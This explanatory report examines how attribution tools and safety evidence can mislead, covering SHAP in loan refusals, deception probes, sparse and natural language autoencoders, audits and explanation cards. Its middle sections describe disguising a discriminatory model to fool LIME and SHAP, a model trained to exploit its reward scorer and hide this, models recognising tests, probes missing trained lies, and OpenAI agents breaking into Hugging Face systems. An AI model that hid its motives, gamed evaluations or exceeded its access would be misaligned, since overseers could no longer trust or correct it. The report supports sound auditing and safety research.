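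The second figure, 0.34, makes the middle of the ranking look less stable than it typically is, because the researchers chose those six features for having the ranks that varied most. Their data preparation may also have added to the instability. They turned 23 features into 79 columns, many of them yes-or-no columns for the repayment status in a particular month. These columns carry similar information, so models that predict equally well can divide importance between them differently. A letter that combined them under "payment record" might be much more stable, but the study didn't test this.

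In other ways the study may underestimate the problem. It cites research on UK mortgages in which SHAP scores became less consistent as defaults became rarer, and many lenders have default rates far below 22%. Its rankings are also averages over all accounts, which can hide the main reason for an individual refusal. These figures can't show how often a new seed would change an individual applicant's letter.

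The paper recommends keeping unstable features out of explanations for customers. A US lender that followed this advice literally could break the law, because it can't omit a principal reason. It would be safer to make the reasons more stable before sending refusal letters, by combining closely related features or averaging the scores of several models. Averaging works only if the lender also uses the same models to make its decisions. Otherwise the letter would describe models that weren't used to refuse the applicant.

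### Hiding a factor

So far, the wrong or unhelpful reasons have come from honest choices. A lender can also have a motive to deceive, for example if its model illegally uses an applicant's sex or race, or if the lender wants to hide a profitable but embarrassing factor from an auditor.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues showed how to disguise a discriminatory model so that both tools make it look harmless. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, which often combine values that no real person has. A model that can recognise such inputs can discriminate against real applicants without discriminating on the artificial ones. The researchers built models that relied on race or sex, using two datasets about crime and one about German loans. LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first for the undisguised models. For the disguised models, the tools shifted importance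 to unrelated features, although the decisions about real people stayed almost the same.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result on one of the crime datasets, mostly with the original code. The disguise's success depended on how well the model could recognise artificial inputs. LIME resisted weak disguises but failed abruptly against better ones, while SHAP began to fail earlier and more gradually. The paper therefore proposes multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score as a defence. This identified the sensitive feature against a wider range of disguises than either tool did alone.

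This is weak evidence that the defence works. The disguises were designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would need one designed to fool the combination. They also didn't test whether the combined score explains undisguised models well. It may not, because they treat SHAP scores as lying between 0 and 1, when SHAP scores can be negative. If both tools give a feature a negative score, multiplying the two scores gives a positive one, which reverses the meaning.

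A lender can hide a factor without a specially built model. If it compares a refused woman only with other women, her sex gets a SHAP score of exactly zero, however much the model relies on it, because everyone in the comparison group has the same value. An auditor who can see the comparison group, called the background data, can easily detect this, but it is almost impossible to detect from the chart alone.

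Auditors with access to a lender's past decisions can compare real applicants who have similar finances but differ in sex or race. This is a better option than trying to build an explanation tool that nobody can fool, because a model designed to fool such tools still discriminates against real applicants. However, close matches may be scarce, and lenders often don't record race. Under the new Regulation B, a difference in outcomes between groups is also no longer enough to show a violation, but it can still help an auditor decide where to look for deliberate discrimination, even when the tool's charts show no sign of it.

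### Is there evidence of harm to customers?

These studies show what can go wrong, but none documents a borrower losing a loan, or a bank wrongly blocking a customer's payment, because someone misread an attribution. The fraud reviews took place under controlled conditions, the Taiwanese accounts date from 2005, and researchers built the disguised models themselves. There appears to be no public case of a lender caught using such a disguise.

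Such harm would be hard to see from outside. A refused applicant gets only a few phrases of explanation, and can't tell which reference group the lender used or whether another would have produced different reasons. An applicant might spend a year trying to raise their income when the problem was their payment record. They would probably blame themselves or the bank's standards rather than its explanation software.

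Regulators could measure part of this without waiting for complaints. A lender that still has the model and the application records can recalculate the reasons for past refusals, once with each reference group that the CFPB accepts, and count how often the main reason changes. It can then improve the factor named in each letter by a realistic amount, leave the other factors unchanged, and check how often the model would have approved the loan.

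## What can go wrong when readings of a model's internals are used as safety evidence?

A lender can check the reasons in a refusal letter by entering different values into its model. People who test language models for safety often want to know things they can't check this way, such as whether a model believes what it says, so they look for evidence in the model's activations.

A deception probe gives each reply a score, and evaluators treat a reply as suspicious if its score passes a threshold. A sparse autoencoder lists active features, with labels such as "deception". A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes a single activation in a few paragraphs of English. Developers use these readings to decide what to investigate before they release a model. Some results also appear in the model's system card, the developer's published report on the model.

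### Turning activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the newest method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They take two extra copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate rebuild, and the researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

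$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. The trained tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the rebuilt activations missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

This score does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable because both copies are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. The researchers asked it to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and they acknowledge that this adds unknown biases. The descriptions may sound like thoughts partly because those summaries did.

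### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the tool's descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers found the same pattern in four other transcripts, each with a different language. They suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

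This is strong corroboration because the training data exist independently of the tool. A second case is harder to interpret. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

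They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how sparse autoencoder features influence an output. The graph showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 early on and given it more weight than the tool's result. This supports their account of where the number came from but doesn't establish what the model intended. Someone who read only the description that mentioned deception could easily have reported that the model had planned to lie.

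The descriptions also contain invented details. One description referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text the model had read. When the researchers checked such claims, they found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. They could only check claims about the text, because nobody can look up what the model was thinking. The error rate for claims about its thoughts is therefore unknown.

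### Does the model know that it is in a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that Claude showed signs of recognising a test of destructive behaviour during coding in 16% of cases, although it never said it suspected one. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations.

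Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that Claude believed it was in a test 26% of the time. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be counted from those errors alone. The rule can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than Claude expressed openly, probably because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage.

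The definition of awareness may also be too broad. The description "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but a model can recognise the format of a famous benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it at that moment.

The best support for the measure is that it changes in the expected direction. It rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with being in a test, and fell when they pushed them the other way. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare tests with one another, which the evidence supports, and not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

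Researchers also tested natural language autoencoders in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Another Claude model acted as the auditor and won if it found this hidden motive. When the auditor had no access to the target's training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, according to Anthropic.

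That is a real improvement, but the auditor with the new tool still failed at least 85% of the time. An audit that finds no hidden motive is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, because such audits usually miss one that does. The choice of layer also mattered. Tools trained on a later layer of the same model never mentioned the scoring system, though they did mention some of the odd habits that came from exploiting it.

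### Deception probes on new kinds of lies

Probes take much less compute to run than natural language autoencoders, and researchers have tested them more widely. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one of the best-known probes to distinguish a model's activations when it is told to be honest from its activations when it is told to deceive. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

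Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). They could match the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe judges a reply by its average score over all tokens, but the code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. When they set it using averages, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes could greatly affect how many lies the probe caught.

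The probe's task is harder when nobody has told the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One of them treats every user as a woman. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about their day into French, it uses feminine word endings, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The model writes out its reasoning before it replies, so the researchers could keep only the cases where the reasoning showed that it believed the user was a woman.

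The table shows how three detectors performed. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column is calculated from the one before it, assuming that 1% of honest replies set off the detector.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Trained lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
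| Probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 5% |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Probabilities of yes and no on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1% |

Another language model that read the written reasoning did better, scoring 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. More encouragingly, all these methods tended to work better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend, with probes that did no better than chance on the smallest models but reached over 90% accuracy on some larger ones. It is unknown whether the trend also holds for models trained to lie.

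In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on replies from models told either to deceive or to be truthful. The probes' AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds. In one of the harder sets, the model gives wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge that it answers differently under neutral conditions. The probes did no better than chance on this set, scoring 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

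More training data often made this worse. Beyond about 560 transcripts, the probes' scores on the familiar lies kept rising while their scores on other kinds fell. A developer who looked only at the familiar lies would think the probe was improving. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly detect the effect of an instruction to lie, which is missing when a model lies for another reason.

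Some of the apparent failure may come from bad labels. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check the labels on the Llama replies in the dangerous-knowledge set. Its judgments differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. But even if all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score about 0.77, so bad labels alone can't explain a score of 0.49.

A probe's high score on a new kind of lie can be misleading. In one test set, models hide dangerous knowledge, usually by saying they don't know the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) found that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this set were such denials. Checking the text for a denial, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916, so a probe with a similar score may have learned only to recognise "I don't know". Control tasks can expose this kind of shortcut if researchers design them for it.

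Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that organisations should give up on a universal deception detector and match probes to specific threats. A single general probe improved their score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They got the larger figure by choosing the probes after seeing the results, though further tests on artificial data suggest it is achievable if the type of deception is known in advance. This advice could help someone monitoring for a known kind of fraud, but it is less useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model deceives people in a way nobody has thought of.

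### When nearly every answer is honest

Even a good probe produces mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive answers, has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Then for every million answers:

| | Probe gives an alarm | Probe stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The share of alarms that are real is

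$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

A report that the probe "detected deception" 10,094 times would therefore be wrong in more than 99% of those cases. The alarms are still useful for deciding which answers to check, because an answer that sets off the probe is about 94 times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real.

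Raising a probe's threshold lowers its false-alarm rate but can also make it miss many more cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive tasks at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Readers can't see this drop in reports that give only an AUROC.

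The false-alarm rates in *AgentDecept* also apply to single turns, and a long task contains many. If each turn in an honest task has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 50-turn task has a 39% chance of at least one. In addition, the deceptive tasks came from Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The result shows that GLM's activations respond to deception in a text, but not that Gemini's own activations would reveal its lies.

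### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user requests that differed from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders had seemed likely to help with unfamiliar cases because, if they split activations into meaningful concepts, a detector that used only a few of those concepts might be less affected by irrelevant details. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

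Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tested sparse autoencoders in four situations where ordinary probes might struggle: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, ordinary logistic regression did better in all four. The sparse autoencoders seemed to help spot misleading correlations and poor data, but simpler methods could do that too.

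Sam Marks, who also worked on Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, objected to judging sparse autoencoders by the DeepMind result. Marks argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce a better detector, because nobody has shown that detectors work better on new data when they use only a few concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was also based on failures in other practical tasks and on known faults, such as missing features, but still thought sparse autoencoders were useful for suggesting hypotheses.

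If a detector built from sparse autoencoder features misses more harmful requests than a simple probe does, an inactive "harmful intent" feature is poor evidence that a request is harmless. Marks may be right about what the experiment implies for sparse autoencoders in general, but that matters less to someone assessing safety evidence.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small neural network as a probe to judge whether film reviews were positive. Its inputs were sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small, an old language model. The researchers used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output. They then changed the features inside the language model and measured the effect on its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

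SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28, and its scores didn't reliably show whether a feature made the model more positive or more negative. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they describe the model accurately.

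Part of the gap may arise because SHAP was explaining the probe, while the measurements were of the language model. SHAP could correctly identify the features the probe uses even if the language model uses others. Similarly, an evaluator who applies SHAP to a deception probe would get a chart showing why the probe raised an alarm, but not why the model gave its answer.

By December 2025, the DeepMind team had shifted its broader strategy away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. The team now recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as probes or reading a model's written reasoning, and testing them on tasks with measurable results. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told 80,000 Hours that probes are simple and boring but work, and called for a range of methods to build confidence that systems are safe.

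### From a silent probe to an honest model

Suppose evaluators run a deception probe on a model's replies in a safety test, and it never gives an alarm. A summary of their report might say that the model is not deceptive. To get there, someone has to make several assumptions:

| Claim | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|
| "No reply scored above the threshold" | None; this is what the evaluators observed |
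| "No reply was the kind of lie the probe learned to detect" | The probe rarely misses that kind of lie |
| "No reply was a lie" | The probe also detects other kinds of lies |
| "The model doesn't lie to its users" | The model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use |
| "The model is not deceptive" | A deceptive model would have to tell lies that it knows are lies |

Evaluators often support the first assumption with a validation test. Suppose the probe caught all 100 lies in that test. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

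$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

A perfect score is therefore still compatible with a miss rate of up to nearly 3%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the probe would have to catch about 3,000 independent examples of lies in a row. The set that Goyal and colleagues used has over 5,000 transcripts for each model but only about 450 different statements, so it provides much less independent evidence than 5,000 unrelated transcripts would. Above all, the calculation applies only to lies of the same kind as those in the test.

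How much a silent probe should reassure anyone depends heavily on whether it can detect other kinds of lies. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is lying about a hidden goal. If the probe catches 95% of such lies and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, its silence lowers that chance to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.99} \approx 5\%.$$

If it catches only 5% of them, as the table of trained lies suggests for one probe, the chance falls only to 49%. In both cases, the evaluator sees only that nothing was flagged.

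It is also doubtful that a model behaves normally during a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found that models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company staff more cautiously. An older model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it had recognised the person, but newer models no longer do. Natural language autoencoders might help to detect such recognition, but the measure of test awareness can't show that a model was unaware of being tested.

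The last assumption fails if a model misleads people without saying anything false, for example by leaving out a warning. It also fails if the model has a harmful goal that it can't report. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that isn't aware enough of its own goals to admit them, even if it were honest. A lie detector would miss such a goal because the model wouldn't be lying about it.

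A model's self-reports are an unreliable check on readings of its internals. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training to Llama 3.3 70B, a widely used model with no special training in deception. Four of its answers were false confessions, including its answer to whether it had a hidden objective.

Cooney and colleagues also describe what evidence would support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal to escape". Evaluators would need test models that are known to be lying, but proving that is itself a form of lie detection, which could limit the tests to lies that are easy to detect. Evaluators would also have to show that a model doesn't make its lies easier to detect in tests than in use, and that their test models are at least as hard to catch lying as models trained by a leading company. Cooney and colleagues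 think current methods can't support such a claim, although a detector may still be useful as one of several tools in an audit.

### Who will read this evidence?

Until now, mostly the developers' own researchers have read these results, but that may change. Krywko reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would get access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings, though the company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Company boards, officials and journalists would probably read summaries of the evaluators' findings.

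Krywko reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. Few people have that expertise. Chiodo also thinks auditors need to talk to staff, because access to a million documents can be as useless as access to none. Auditors also need to talk to staff when they review probe results, since the choice of threshold and training data may be clear only to the people who made it.

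Outside investigators have had little chance to check such details. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Under such conditions, auditors could read a developer's probe results but probably couldn't test the probe on new kinds of lies.

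None of these studies tested how auditors, officials or managers interpret a probe score or a natural language description. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists given ready-made SHAP charts often settled for the answer that looked most obvious. Natural language descriptions could make this problem worse, because a paragraph that begins "the model suspects" is easy to read and, unlike a technical-looking bar chart, seems to need no interpretation.

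## Can better tools and documentation prevent overconfident conclusions?

People have little reason to ask what a chart or description leaves out if it seems to need no interpretation. Some researchers want whoever produces an explanation to write down the missing information. Others want to redesign the software so that people think before they accept its output, or to replace opaque models with ones people can read.

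### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose attaching a card to each explanation that says in plain words which conclusions it supports. The company supplying the explanation has to work out those conclusions, so the reader doesn't need to know the theory. Their first card is for a refused loan applicant and accompanies a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed the decision.

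Suppose a bank writes to tell a 32-year-old with $4,000 in their account that they would get the loan if they had $14,000. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. This plan assumes that being 34 won't change the answer, and the applicant probably also assumes that having more than $14,000 can't hurt. Either assumption can be wrong if the bank uses a complicated model, and the applicant couldn't tell from the letter.

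The researchers made their card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises an applicant with no savings to open a savings account and build it up to 100 marks. It says this advice holds for any savings above 100 marks, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. According to the card, housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. It also says similar applicants under the age of 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved get the same refusal and the same advice.

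These statements are reliable because a decision tree sorts people into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same decision. The researchers find the limits in three steps:

1. Find the box the applicant would be in after following the advice. The approval holds for any further change that keeps the applicant in this box.
2. Shift that box back by the size of the advised change.
3. Find where the shifted box overlaps the applicant's present box. Everyone in the overlap is refused now and would be approved after the same change.

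In the $14,000 example, suppose the approval box covers balances from $14,000 to $30,000 at ages 25 to 40. The applicant's plan works because they will still be in the box at 34. Shifting the box back by $10,000 makes it cover balances from $4,000 to $20,000. If the refusal box covers balances below $14,000 at ages 30 to 50, it overlaps the shifted box at balances from $4,000 to $14,000 and ages 30 to 40. A 35-year-old with $3,000 is outside this overlap and would be refused again after saving another $10,000.

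Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual with no such region around it gives no information about the model's other predictions, in the technical sense they defined in earlier work. The region can still be too small to be useful, but the card shows when it is. Cards can also expose odd rules. On another of their cards, for a model that predicts income, the suggested change is to get a master's degree, but the better prediction is guaranteed only if the person doesn't go on to get a higher degree.

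The boxes are easiest to find in a single decision tree, where they can be read directly. The boosted models common in banking combine many trees, so the boxes are harder to find and may be much smaller. The card also describes only the current model, so its advice may no longer hold if the bank retrains the model before the applicant returns.

The second card is for a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction of heart disease. Suppose a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age, and 53-year-olds on the same chart have scores around zero. The doctor may conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. In one of the researchers' examples, age scores rose with age among similar patients, but the prediction fell when the researchers raised the patient's age and changed nothing else. The patient's other SHAP scores can also change with age, and a chart of age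 scores doesn't show those changes.

To make the card, the researchers take the 50 most similar patients and plot their scores for age. They give each patient a range of other ages and record how the prediction changes. Dotted lines on the chart mark the largest and smallest changes. If making these patients ten years older always raises the prediction by between 0.1 and 0.2, the doctor can say that the predicted risk rises with age. If the change ranges from −0.3 to +0.2, the doctor can't say whether it rises or falls.

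The chart can be read in the obvious way if the model is additive, like the GAMs in Kaur and colleagues' studies. Günther and colleagues proved a version of this for models that are only roughly additive near the patient. Let $\varepsilon$ limit how much each feature's score varies, on average, among patients with the same value of that feature. Then some additive model $g$ comes close to the real model $f$ in that region:

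$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] \le d^2 \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the number of features. This guarantee can be weak. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it allows a typical error of about 0.32, which is larger than the patient's score for age. The dotted lines are more useful in practice, but they come from only 50 patients, and another patient could fall outside them. Those patients also aren't very similar. In the published card, they are men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol levels from 157 to 325.

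The researchers leave user testing to future work. They cite a study of lay users by VanNostrand and colleagues as evidence that counterfactuals are easier to understand when they give a region instead of a single point. That finding supports the loan card more than the SHAP card, which they admit is more technical. They also argue that cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. From 2 December 2027, the Act will require makers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring tools, to give the businesses that use them the information needed to interpret the output.

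### Documenting methods and assumptions

Saliency cards describe a method instead of a single explanation. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) lists ten attributes that users should consider, including whether the method gives the same result every time, how much it depends on its settings, and whether it responds to changes in the model. For example, a hospital would learn from the card for Integrated Gradients that using a black baseline for X-rays is risky, because black pixels then always score zero, even if they show a fracture.

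The researchers interviewed nine people. Eight had used saliency methods, and all eight had chosen methods partly because they were popular. With the cards, they needed only a few minutes to pick one that suited their task. Their needs conflicted, which suggests no single default would suit everyone. A computational biologist wanted maps that highlighted very few features, so colleagues could check each one. A developer wanted to see every relevant feature, to avoid missing a shortcut the model had learned.

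The interviews didn't test whether people with cards made better choices or misread fewer maps. Several of the nine interviewees had also developed saliency methods. People will read a card when an interviewer hands it to them, but busy hospital staff may not read one at work.

Sarpong and Commey wrote their ten-item checklist for people who publish attributions. Three items define the question by specifying the model output, the features and the reference data. Four describe the method, including how it treats absent features and how much its results vary by chance. The last three cover evidence: a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. A clinical paper that followed the checklist would have to name its reference data, which many readers now have to guess.

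The first of Sarpong and Commey's two worked examples, a credit-risk model, takes only a paragraph. They report that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71), so the scores may understate their joint effect. They also say that the SHAP calculation is exact, with "no sampling error", but it is exact only for the 1,000 samples used as reference data, and a different sample could give different scores. The checklist helps an expert to notice this, but a loan officer would probably take "no sampling error" as a guarantee. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal and report no test of it with readers.

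Research on models' internals has a similar problem with unstated assumptions. A researcher edits an activation, the output changes as expected, and the paper says it has found the mechanism. That conclusion assumes, among other things, that the edit didn't activate a route the model normally leaves unused. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to follow five rules:

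1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

Documentation can help by stating the assumptions behind a tool. For example, researchers had treated the features learned by sparse autoencoders as the model's basic units, but later work found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If readers had seen that assumption in writing, they would have known which claims the finding weakened.

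Lin and Liu deliberately selected ten papers, which one person coded. None had a section on these assumptions. Five treated a good score on a test as support for a causal claim without discussing the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. A second audit of 30 papers, with two coders, also found no such section. But those coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would have missed a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed only weakly about whether papers disclosed assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

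The audits suggest that disclosure is rare, but they can't show that it would change what readers conclude. Officials and managers who read only a summary of a safety evaluation might never see the list.

### Making people think first

Documentation works only if people read it. Cognitive forcing tries to make people think for themselves by interrupting them before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested it in an online experiment with 199 participants. People looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, gave advice with an explanation meant to resemble SHAP's.

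Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once. The forcing designs made others click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. These are the results for picking the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
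| How complex the system seemed (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Since the AI was right three times out of four, the table implies that people with forcing got about 67% right when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing could lower accuracy when a tool is rarely wrong.

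The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so we can't conclude from the experiment that giving your own answer first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, though not more difficult. An analyst who reviews 100 cases a day would also spend 50 minutes waiting if each case had a 30-second delay.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase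 mental load and reduce performance. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), counts forcing among the methods with positive effects, but notes that studies seldom measure whether people reflect.

All of this evidence comes from people using AI advice rather than interpreting a SHAP chart or a probe. The closest comparison is the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, in which people without ready-made charts were more accurate but took about 15 minutes longer. An attribution tool could apply the same idea by prompting analysts to write down which features they expect to matter before it draws the chart.

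### Showing what the chart depends on

SHAP software could require users to choose a reference group, such as approved applicants, before it draws a chart. This would prevent people from relying on a default they have never noticed. A lender could still hide the effect of sex by comparing a woman only with other women, so the chart should also name the reference group.

Software could also show a margin of error. *The Explanation Game* (2019) treats a SHAP score as the average of many scores, each comparing the applicant with one reference person. If the scores for income average +12 over 100 reference people, with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is $20/\sqrt{100} = 2$ and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 8 to 16.

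That interval reflects only the software's random choice of 100 people from the chosen group. Switching from all customers to approved ones could move the score well outside it. The interval also doesn't show how much the individual comparisons vary. If they follow a bell curve, income counts against the applicant in about 27% of them, though a reader could easily take "8 to 16" to mean that income almost always helps.

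*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses intervals to separate features whose importance is robust from those whose importance is fragile. It evaluates the method "from the viewpoint of a practitioner", but its experiments are calculations and involved no practitioners. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues offers a little evidence about users. Participants who saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. That percentage described the AI's advice, though, and a margin of error on an explanation might work differently.

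Tools can also show several explanations together. *XALIGN* displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores next to rules extracted from the same model. Three specialists who tried it found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explanation methods found it harder to connect the rules with the scores, and most non-specialists would probably have the same difficulty. The developers in Okeson and colleagues' study also became less certain when they saw several rankings. Neither study measured whether people reached better conclusions.

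Software could run some sanity checks automatically, for example by redrawing each saliency map with random weights and reporting how similar the two maps are. One person interviewed by Boggust and colleagues doubted that such tests are always fair. A good method could fail if the model doesn't need the randomised layer, and a useless one could pass, as Binder and colleagues pointed out. If the software showed a green tick for every pass, people might trust a bad map more than they would without the check.

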